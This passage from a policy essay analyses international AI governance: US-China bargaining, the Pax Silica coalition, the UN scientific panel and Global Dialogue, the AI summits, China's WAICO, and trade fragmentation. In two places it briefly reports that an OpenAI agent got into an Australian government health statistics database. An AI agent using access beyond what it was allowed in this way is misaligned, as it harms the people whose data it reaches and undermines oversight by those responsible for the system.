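They therefore counted shared infrastructure, along with evaluations, among the harder areas. Even verification research carries some risk, because designing a device to monitor chips may require each side to explain its hardware, and a partner could build in a hidden flaw that later lets it fake compliance. The authors suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find such flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed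 resolution. Such restrictions are a practical way to ease Coe and Vaynman's problem because they limit what inspectors can learn.

Shared infrastructure could mean a joint computing cluster for safety research. One partner might use the cluster to build something dangerous, but the others would be more likely to notice than if that partner had used its own machines.

Self-interest can explain all of this. Bucknall and colleagues mention that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because an accidental Soviet launch would also have been a disaster for Americans. A leading AI country might share a safety technique for the same reason.

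However, the paper calls its ranking preliminary and doesn't try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so the safest areas may also be the ones where cooperation achieves least. Its authors all work at Western institutions, and Chinese officials might rate the risks differently.

### Cooperation and competition side by side

In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) predicts that technical cooperation on AI will continue indefinitely alongside great-power competition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or exceed people across many kinds of work. Max divides it into commercial systems for the public ("low") and secret state systems for intelligence and war ("high"). Governments and companies could cooperate on standards and safety protocols for commercial systems while state security services raced to build the secret ones.

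The prediction draws on Casier's 2020 study of relations between the European Union and Russia, which found that trade, energy and educational exchanges continued while security relations collapsed. This is partly because engineers and traders deal with each other directly and think about particular problems, whereas political leaders see the rival from a distance and judge it by its supposed character. Cooperation among the engineers therefore rarely changes the leaders' minds. Conflict between leaders doesn't automatically disrupt practical cooperation either, but leaders can choose to disrupt it, for example through sanctions or export controls.

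This supports the idea that cooperation can survive hostility, but it gives little reason to expect small agreements to grow into large ones. A joint standard for reporting incidents might last for decades without bringing verified restraint any closer. The European example is also less reassuring than it was in 2020, because European governments cut much of their energy trade with Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The two kinds of system are also not fully separate. Max notes that state programmes take techniques from commercial AI without adopting its cooperative habits, so a government may come to see even ordinary research exchanges as help for a rival's military.

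### When governments disagree about the danger

This view depends on both governments seeing a danger large enough to outweigh their rivalry. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that AI agreements could be stable if countries valued winning the race at no more than about 1.5 times what they already have and saw roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination. It adds that a serious effort to reach an agreement is unlikely if the risk looks very low.

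Estimates of the danger can be far higher. In one version of the simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if two countries race at full speed. If both pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, it falls to 27%, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3%. In the earlier example, a government that accepted the 53-point drop from the shorter pause would value that pause at 53% of 50, or 26.5, and would accept the deal at a k of up to about 15. A government that thought the danger was 2% would accept it only up to a k of 2.5. Both governments could be acting sensibly, given their different estimates of the danger.

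In the same simulation, a 12-month pause by one country alone reduces the risk to 29%, almost as much as a joint pause does. But pausing alone lets the country's rival move ahead. A joint pause prevents this, so even a government frightened of the danger may insist on one.

It isn't clear what would bring the two governments' beliefs closer together. A frightening accident might, but in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War made governments much more open to arms control. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, points out that an understanding reached in a crisis may be too vague to last.

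Some critics think a shared danger will never be enough to make rivals cooperate. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, argues that hostile states won't limit the capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement. If Beijing or Washington sees advanced AI as critical to its future power, that objection applies to restraint on AI too. Like Mearsheimer's, it is a weaker objection to incident warnings.

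Jervis offers some historical evidence for the critics. Nuclear war threatened both superpowers for decades, yet arms control made its greatest progress as the Soviet system was liberalising under Mikhail Gorbachev, even though the danger hadn't suddenly grown. Vaynman reads such moments differently, arguing that political upheaval in a rival country can help because it makes other governments less sure of their assumptions about it. A government that is 90% certain its rival will cheat won't bother to negotiate, but if upheaval brings that down towards 50%, a deal with intrusive inspections becomes worth trying. On her account, the two sides don't have to become friends, but a shared danger may do little while each is convinced that the other will cheat.

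Disagreement about the danger itself may be easier to overcome, because the more frightened side can offer better terms. Suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 2% and B puts it at 50%. With a k of 3, A refuses the original terms. If B gives up 1 of its 6 to A, each side gets 5 before counting the danger, so the gap disappears and A accepts at any k. B is still far better off than it would be without a deal. With AI, though, the side that asks for restraint may also be behind. The leader would then have to decide whether its rival is really afraid or just wants time to catch up.

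## The view that national strength and alliances should come first

Two groups would put national strength ahead of agreements with rivals. One holds that a government answers to its own citizens and shouldn't let a world body make decisions about AI for them. The other would accept international commitments, but first within a small group of friendly states, which can build up a lead and negotiate with China afterwards. The Trump administration takes both positions, which conflict little because the alliances it has set up place few binding obligations on their members.

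### Answering to citizens

Voters can vote out a government whose AI rules they dislike, but not a secretariat in Geneva or the foreign governments that vote on its rules. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), the US president's science adviser, similarly argued that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He also warned that centralised control in the name of safety could become a tool of tyranny, and that a focus on speculative risks shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

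The administration has acted on this reasoning well beyond AI. On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), which told agencies to stop participating in and funding 31 UN bodies and 35 other organisations. For the UN bodies, the order applies only as far as the law permits. The memorandum followed a review that Trump ordered in February 2025. That review continues and may lead to more withdrawals.

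The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* gives two main reasons for the withdrawal. It says some of the bodies push "globalist agendas" that conflict with American sovereignty, while others work on important problems but cost taxpayers a lot and achieve little. Secretary of State Marco Rubio likewise called the organisations redundant, mismanaged or ineffective, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2026). Reform could in principle answer the complaint about results but not the one about sovereignty, since a more effective world body would constrain the United States more.

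Few of the 66 deal with technology. The closest to AI are the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cyber defences, and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. Several others are scientific, including the UN University and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). People who want governments to share one assessment of AI's risks often take the IPCC as their model. The memorandum also lists the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their arms imports and exports. It doesn't list the International Telecommunication Union, which works on technical standards, or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. So the administration has not, so far, withdrawn from every body that sets standards or sends inspectors abroad.

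American officials have bluntly opposed international control of AI at the UN. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN counterproductive. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he would not "stifle growth" of AI, which he described as bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

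These statements don't rule out the easier kinds of cooperation. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said in June 2026 that the administration was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and risks to physical infrastructure. It had not yet decided how, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). Washington also sent an adviser to the UN's dialogue on AI governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In September, it agreed with Beijing to open a channel for AI incidents.

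Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI alone with the position of other leaders, even Xi Jinping. But the United States is not alone in its objections on the UN's role. In November, the European Union also objected to a draft that would affirm the UN's part in bringing countries together on civilian AI. A UN committee passed the draft by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

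The argument from accountability is weakest where one country's AI harms people in another. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australians can't vote out the government that regulates OpenAI. A nationalist would reply that the Australian government can raise the matter directly with the US government, without any world body. That is a fair answer for a close ally, but a country with less influence on the US government may not get far.

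### What allies have agreed to

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chain, build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. He argued that eventually even its adversaries would do better to accept that bargain than to keep competing.

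Starting with a small group of countries makes agreement easier. Suppose each government has a 5% chance of rejecting a proposed clause, independently of the others, and everyone must accept it. The chance that all accept is about 60% for ten governments, 28% for 25, and 1 in 20,000 for the UN's 193 members. Real governments influence each other, and UN bodies can decide by majority vote, but a large group that needs consensus will usually have to leave a lot out of its agreement.

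Pax Silica is the closest match to Amodei's coalition, although it includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded it in December 2025. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The figures agree if Taiwan takes part without having signed.

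| Text | Signatories | What they agree to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Strengthen critical supply chains and coordinate on economic security |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 | Prefer pro-growth policies to strict AI regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Coordinate protection of AI technology and infrastructure |

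The summary of the June statement comes from MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that the ten San Francisco signatories are the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories proposed working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security.

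Critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and Bean reports their complaint that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much, if any, the department had spent. The department has also proposed up to $50 million for a system that would verify cargo shipments cryptographically, starting in Panama. If the system works, a similar one might one day help inspectors track AI chips, as a verified agreement with China would require.

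The allies have agreed quickly, but on texts that commit them to little. Their leverage comes from what their companies make. Some observers describe Pax Silica as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), though the State Department has always presented it as more about AI than semiconductors.

The American AI Exports Program tries to extend the coalition's reach through sales. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages, which combine hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. The government selects some and promotes them to foreign buyers. Selected packages may get priority in export licensing and referrals for federal financing, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains. The first call closed in June 2026 with 78 applications, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement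 on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

The programme would gain influence through buyers' use of American AI, without requiring them to sign up to any AI policy. The U.S. Department of Commerce wants the world's AI infrastructure to rest on American technology, standards and values. In New Delhi, Kratsios also announced new financing for developing countries, a scheme to include partners' companies in the American packages, and a branch of the Peace Corps that will send technical volunteers.

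### Self-reliance in China and sovereignty in Europe

China's leaders make a similar case for national strength. The country's five-year plan for 2021–25 treated self-reliance in science and technology as a strategic support for national development. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to apply the principle to AI and to build hardware and software that China controls. He had given the reason in a 2018 speech to Chinese scientists, saying that a country can't get key technologies by asking for them, buying them or begging for them. A few weeks before that speech, the US government had banned American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm that relied on American chips.

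European officials want to depend less on others without cutting themselves off. In June 2026 the EU signed the Pax Silica declaration, shortly after the Commission adopted a Technological Sovereignty Package that includes a second Chips Act to make semiconductor supplies more resilient. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the two as compatible, on the grounds that international cooperation makes European technology more competitive and so contributes to sovereignty.

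American officials define sovereignty differently. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Helberg criticised governments that try to build every layer of the supply chain at home. He proposed "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to the next breakthrough. For Kratsios, real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best technology available, because no country can make all of it. He is probably right about that, but these definitions also suit a country that wants to sell its technology.

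Buyers have reason to worry about depending on American technology. For 18 days in June 2026, two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide because of the US government, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). A shutdown like that would cut off a country that rents access to a model in America, but not one that runs an open model in its own data centre. Kratsios promises partners infrastructure of their own, which partly meets this concern, but they would still need to buy the next generation of chips.

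### Whether a lead produces an offer

Supporters of bargaining from strength say a weak party is offered nothing. A simple model shows where they are right. Suppose the United States and China are racing for a prize worth 10, and the loser gets nothing. The race has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If they agree on restraint, they avoid the disaster and can divide the prize as they like.

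If each government has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4 to each. Neither will accept a deal that gives it less than 4, which leaves 2 to bargain over. The table shows what happens when the odds change, and when the two governments disagree about them.

| US chance of winning, as Washington sees it | As Beijing sees it | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Left to bargain over |
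|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.8 | 7.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 50% | 7.2 | 4 | Nothing (1.2 short) |

The weaker side might have to settle for as little as 0.8, so a government has good reason to want a lead before it negotiates. The lead improves its terms but doesn't change the total amount to bargain over. When both governments agree on the odds, that amount is always 2, because it comes entirely from avoiding the disaster.

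A lead can also prevent a deal if the rival doesn't believe the lead is real. In the last row, the two governments' demands add up to more than the prize, and the chance of disaster would have to reach about 29% for any deal to satisfy both. Their public statements suggest that they see the race differently, though both may be boasting. Kratsios said in New Delhi that American chips were many times more advanced than the alternatives, and that supposed breakthroughs elsewhere showed signs of American work. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from China's Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain and predicts in its title that they will fail.

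A strong government also won't offer much if it isn't worried. If Washington puts its chance of winning at 90% and sees no danger in the race, the least it will accept rises from 7.2 to 9. Even if China still fears a 20% chance of disaster, only 0.2 is left to bargain over.

The United States may also be tempted to wait. If the two sides split what is left evenly, it gets 5 from a deal when the odds are even and 8.2 once its chance of winning is 90%. If it expects to reach 90%, it does better to hold out, even if waiting adds a 20% chance of disaster, since 0.8 × 8.2 is about 6.6, still more than 5. China, meanwhile, would want to settle early or race harder. If Washington won't settle, China is left with the second option, as in a security dilemma.

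China's pursuit of self-reliance looks partly like such a response. Xi's 2018 speech followed the ZTE ban, and chip controls have since given Beijing further reason to make its own chips. But China set targets for replacing foreign components in its 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, before the tariff war began. Supporters of a lead can therefore argue that American restraint would not have stopped China from building its strength, and would have left Washington with less to bargain with.

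They can also say that the agreement on an incident channel shows Beijing will deal with an administration that puts strength first. But the agreement is weak evidence that the two sides would accept limits, since exchanging warnings doesn't require either to hold back.

Amodei at least proposes offering adversaries a share of the benefits of AI in return for giving up the race. Judging by their subjects, none of the San Francisco working groups will work out terms to offer Beijing. If the allies worked out terms now, Chinese officials would have some reason to consider restraint before the gap widened, and Washington would find it harder to keep putting off a deal.

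## The view that the UN, regional bodies and middle powers can carry cooperation

If the United States and China can't agree on limits for AI, about 190 other governments can still work with each other. Many already do, in the UN, the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and elsewhere. Supporters of this view think such bodies can organize much of the cooperation on AI without waiting for the superpowers, and that what they build now will shape any later deal.

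Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, want the UN at the centre of cooperation on AI because data and AI models cross borders so easily that no country can protect itself with its own rules. They cite a count of AI incidents that rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of that rise must come from wider use of AI and more press coverage, so the count is a poor guide to how fast the danger has grown, though their basic argument doesn't depend on it.

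### What 1,041 policy documents have in common

If rivalry were splitting the world's AI rules, the split should show in what international bodies write. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov's team at Cambridge spent two years looking for it. The team analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, covering a decade. Turobov names eight of the bodies, which are the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization, NATO, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20.

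He found that the bodies had settled on much the same priorities. They want someone to be accountable for an algorithm's decisions, and they want to protect data, help workers adapt, cooperate on security, and use AI for health and the climate. They disagree about how to pursue them. On transparency, APEC relies on officials to decide whether a use of AI is appropriate before it starts. ASEAN wants citizens to be told when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in the local culture, while the G20 has members follow common principles in their own ways.

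Turobov calls such rules functionally equivalent, meaning that they achieve the same outcome by different means. Countries accept each other's driving licences for a similar reason, even though their driving tests differ. If regulators judged foreign AI rules by how well they protect people, they could cooperate without first agreeing on a single law. He also thinks this kind of agreement lasts longer than a negotiated one, because a new government can withdraw from a deal but still faces the problems that led its predecessor to the same priorities as other countries.

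His own example doesn't quite work, though. He says all four approaches let the people affected examine, contest and correct an AI decision. But if a rule only requires officials to approve a system in advance, someone refused a benefit may never learn that AI was involved, and so can't contest its role. Reading policy documents isn't enough to tell whether two rules are equivalent, so somebody has to check what happens to people under each.

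The bodies may also be less independent of each other than the finding suggests. The United States belongs to at least six of the eight, and Turobov says the OECD's 2019 principles had become a baseline for the G20 by 2024. Some of the convergence is therefore probably copying. His article also doesn't explain how the team decided that two documents shared a priority, which matters because almost any government would endorse something as broad as "data protection".

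Turobov stresses that the common priorities came from common problems, not from negotiation. Even if the finding is right, then, these priorities are closer to what Keohane calls harmony than to cooperation. They last because nobody had to give anything up, so they are a poor guide to whether states would accept limits on frontier AI, which would require some of them to make concessions.

Still, shared priorities give negotiators a starting point, and Turobov's account of ASEAN shows how countries without leading AI companies can use them. ASEAN works with the United States on compatible standards, discusses China's governance proposals, and cooperates with India on digital infrastructure, without aligning with any of them. A body that hosts talks can also choose what goes on the agenda.

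### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies on AI (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Neither can make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual assessment of existing research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners.

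The consensus ended six months later, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United States demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia, the Inquirer reported. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called both bodies a "significant overreach" and told the UN to keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

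The 117 wanted different things from the panel. China's delegate asked it to make capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI) a core issue. Britain's delegate cared more about the panel's independence and asked the members to publish their working procedures. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it suspected that the expert Russia had nominated had close ties to the Russian state.

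The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had about three months to write its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, which came out on 1 July 2026. The panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also said that governments need evidence to regulate well but may find that it is too late to act once the evidence is clear. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety.

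Five days later the first Dialogue opened in Geneva, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The United States sent an adviser. China made a joint statement with the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared the statements that governments submitted and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China didn't mention human rights. Japan's statement didn't mention them either, so the split didn't follow the usual blocs.

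Many speakers called for more coordination but said little about where governments could deal with AI as a threat to peace or security. The scholars thought wider access to the technology was the only common theme that might produce commitments. The meeting ended with calls for an inclusive and beneficial system of governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

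### The AI summits

Britain started a separate series of summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, where safety was the main subject. Later hosts broadened the theme, and the declarations from Paris and New Delhi attracted many more signatories. The United States and China have each signed some of the summit declarations and refused to sign others.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Main promise |
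|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Identify the risks of frontier AI together |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Refused | Signed | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Signed | Signed | Spread AI's benefits through voluntary schemes |

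The United States and China both signed at Bletchley and in New Delhi. At Bletchley, governments knew little about frontier models and mostly promised to study them, and the New Delhi commitments were voluntary. The Seoul statement was the most specific about severe risks, and China did not sign it. In Paris, the United States and Britain both refused to sign. Britain complained that the text did not address national security enough and lacked practical detail on global governance.

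The side agreements achieved more. In Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise was voluntary, but no government had promised such restraint. Governments also set up a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, with members as different as Kenya, Singapore and the United States. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh mention its joint testing of frontier models. China wasn't a founding member, so the network shows what middle powers can do with one superpower, but not whether they could do it with both.

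The Bletchley summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio sits on the UN panel too, and he and the journalist Maria Ressa issued a message with its first report. Evidence and people have therefore moved from a forum that Britain started to one that the General Assembly controls.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

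China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement to create it, and nine more had joined by mid-August. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan, Vietnam and Serbia. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, notes that most of the 37 have limited technological capabilities.

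Magliveras (2026) gives the fullest legal account of WAICO, which deals only with civilian AI. Its members are to coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, cooperate on research and open-source software, and match countries that need AI with suppliers. Any state may apply to join. Members pay annual contributions, and WAICO may also take money from companies and individuals if its Council approves.

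The Council makes the decisions. Two thirds of the members must attend, and they try to reach consensus. If they can't, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend. If exactly 26 attended and nobody abstained, 18 votes would be enough to pass a proposal, so China could lose a vote.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, which worries Magliveras because if WAICO began with three members, two could meet and decide matters on their own. He says a single vote would be enough for a decision, but a two-thirds majority of two requires both votes. China ratified first, in November 2026. WAICO was not yet fully operating then, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026), a report on a Chinese foreign ministry briefing.

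Magliveras describes no provision in the agreement for inspecting AI developers or limiting what they build. China has promised that WAICO membership would place no "unnecessary" restrictions on a country's AI development and would leave it free to work with others, according to CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day issue binding guidelines, which could influence the UN's discussions.

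The case for WAICO is that developing countries want AI and have had little say over it. Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to their call. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and described WAICO as a "natural development" of China's 2023 proposals on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is only 1,000 places a year shared among all of them, but a small ministry with no AI specialists could gain a lot by sending two or three people.

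Others suspect that China is building a bloc. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. A country that trains its engineers in China and buys systems built to Chinese standards may find it expensive to switch later, even if it is formally free to do so. American export packages create the same kind of dependence.

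The membership lists partly support the suspicion, since none of the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration is among the 37 on SESEC's list. García-Herrero (2026) argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that the US and China are building rival technology blocs, but that a clean break is impossible because software crosses borders much more easily than hardware.

Washington may do more than Beijing to turn WAICO into a bloc. American officials were drafting a letter telling 35 countries they couldn't belong to both camps, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). If they enforce that, a government that joined for the training places may lose access to American technology and come to rely on China after all. This would be another case of the security dilemma, because the American response to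 a feared bloc would help create one. Middle powers have more influence while both sides are still courting them.

### Whether bodies without AI developers can matter

The main objection to this view is that the most dangerous systems will probably come from a few companies in the United States and China, and nobody outside those two countries can make those companies stop. The UN's panel and Dialogue can't make rules. No African Union or ASEAN country has a frontier developer. WAICO's members include China, which does have frontier developers, but the organization is not designed to restrain them.

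Some middle powers have leverage of their own. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. But a rule about sales would not cover a developer that used its strongest model only inside its own laboratory, to do research or build the next model. The Dutch government has mostly used its leverage to support American export controls on China. In theory it could ask both superpowers to accept safety conditions, but it would risk its alliance with the United States and its trade with China.

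Supporters reply that these bodies can change what the superpowers believe, even if they can't give them orders. In the earlier example based on Grieco's formula, a government with a *k* of 3 refused a deal when it put the chance of disaster at 2%, but accepted once it put the chance above 4%. Suppose the UN panel one day estimated the chance at 10%, and the government gave that figure a weight of *v* and its own figure a weight of 1 − *v*. Its new estimate, in per cent, would be

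2(1 − *v*) + 10*v* = 2 + 8*v*,

which passes 4 once *v* is more than a quarter. The panel wouldn't have to win the government over completely.

The Trump administration voted against the panel's appointment and may give its conclusions no weight. A later administration might take them seriously, and China, which voted for the panel, would find them awkward to dismiss. The larger weakness is that the panel reviews existing research, while the companies do most of the testing and keep their strongest models to themselves for a time. Unless the companies share more, the panel's reports will tend to lag behind current dangers.

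These bodies can also supply legitimacy. A government that distrusts both superpowers has little reason to accept an American or Chinese account of AI's risks, but may accept one from a panel with experts from every region. Small and middle-sized states did much of the work of setting up the panel. Spain and Costa Rica steered the resolution through the Assembly, and El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue. Standards that such states helped write should also be easier to enforce in their own countries, where people will use a lot of AI built abroad.

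These forums are also likely to survive disputes between the superpowers. American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in May 2024 and did not agree to a further dialogue until September 2026. The Global Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and the panel's members serve until February 2029, despite the American objection and the wider US withdrawals from international bodies. The forums are likely to last partly because membership requires so little of governments. If governments started to use the Dialogue to negotiate real limits on AI, some of them would probably leave.

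Some useful work doesn't require anyone to accept limits. The new US-China channel for AI incidents needs a definition of an incident, and so will any country that has to report one or respond to it. An OpenAI agent got into a government health database in Australia, which has no frontier developer. Australia and countries like it could agree on what a developer should tell the government of an affected country, and how soon, and then make those terms a condition of selling AI to their public services. OpenAI would then have a commercial reason to comply, regardless of relations between the US and China.

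## How far trade, investment and AI research have split into blocs

Politically opposed countries now trade and invest less with each other than they otherwise would. The gap is much smaller than it was during the Cold War, and most of it comes from the disputes between the United States and China and between Russia and the West. This is a problem for AI cooperation because the two countries that build the strongest models are reducing their ties with each other, even though the world as a whole is still closely connected.

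### How economists measure a political gap in trade

Large economies trade more than small ones, and neighbours trade more than distant countries. Economists call the standard equation for this pattern a gravity model because it resembles Newton's law of gravity. To find the effect of politics on trade, they have to account for everything else that affects it.

*Changing Global Linkages* (Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues, 2024) compares how trade between blocs and trade within them changed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It sorts countries by their votes in the UN General Assembly. The quarter closest to the United States form one bloc, the quarter closest to China form the other, and the rest count as nonaligned.

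An invented example shows why this needs some care. Suppose Germany and France are in one bloc and China and Pakistan are in the other. Sales from each exporter to each buyer stood at 100 before the invasion, and now look like this:

| Exporter | Sales to France | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 110 | 87 |
| Pakistan | 97 | 99 |

Germany sells 21% less to China, across the political divide, than to France. Pakistan is on the other side of the divide, and sells only 2% less to France than to China. The gaps differ because China is buying less from everyone, which exaggerates Germany's gap and hides most of Pakistan's. Multiplying the two ratios (0.79 and 0.98) and taking the square root cancels out the effect of weak Chinese demand and gives 0.88, a political gap of 12%.

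The full model does this for all pairs of countries at once:

ln(expected trade) = *βBP* + *γNP* + pair effect + exporter effect + importer effect

*B* is 1 for two countries in opposite blocs, *N* is 1 if at least one of them is nonaligned, and *P* is 1 from 2022 onwards. Otherwise, each is 0. The pair effect accounts for things that stay the same, such as distance and a common language. The exporter and importer effects vary over time, so they absorb recessions and policies that apply to all partners. *β* therefore measures the change in trade across the divide, compared with trade inside a bloc.

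Gopinath and colleagues estimated *β* at −0.1244, which means that trade between the blocs fell about 12% relative to trade within them (e^−0.1244 ≈ 0.88). The number of newly announced foreign investment projects between the blocs fell about 20% by the same measure. These declines are relative, so if trade within the blocs had grown by 10%, trade between them would have fallen by only about 3%.

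The estimates are also fairly uncertain. The standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly a 2% to 21% fall for trade, and a 37% fall to a 2% rise for investment. When Gopinath and colleagues used smaller blocs and left more countries nonaligned, the estimated fall in trade stayed at about 12% and the estimated fall in investment shrank to about 9%, but neither was statistically significant.

Airaudo, de Soyres and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Geopolitical Fragmentation* that divisions measured by UN votes vary a lot with the years and types of vote a researcher chooses. They still found strong evidence that politically distant countries were trading less with each other. The evidence on holdings of foreign shares and bonds was weaker.

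### Why world trade has held up

In the *DHL Global Connectedness Tracker*, Altman and Bastian (2026) found no general retreat from globalisation. Their index covers 14 kinds of international flows, including trade, investment, research collaboration and travel. A score of 0% would mean that nothing crossed a border, and 100% that borders and distance made no difference. The index reached a record 25.4% in 2022, and they project 25.0% for 2025. The title of NYU Stern's announcement, *Globalization Holds Firm at a Record Level* (2026), is therefore slightly overstated, but the projection is only 0.4 percentage points below the record. DHL commissioned the work and makes its money carrying goods across borders, so it has an interest in good news about globalisation, but the underlying figures come mostly from customs offices, international organisations and commercial databases.

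These findings are compatible with those of Gopinath and colleagues, partly because little trade crosses the divide. Altman and Bastian classify 12% of world goods trade in 2025 as trade between the blocs of close American and Chinese allies. If trade between the blocs is at that level after a 12% loss, its share would otherwise have been about 13.6%, so the missing trade is about 1.6% of the world total. Some of it has probably moved to other partners. The 1.6% figure is rough because the two studies draw their blocs differently.

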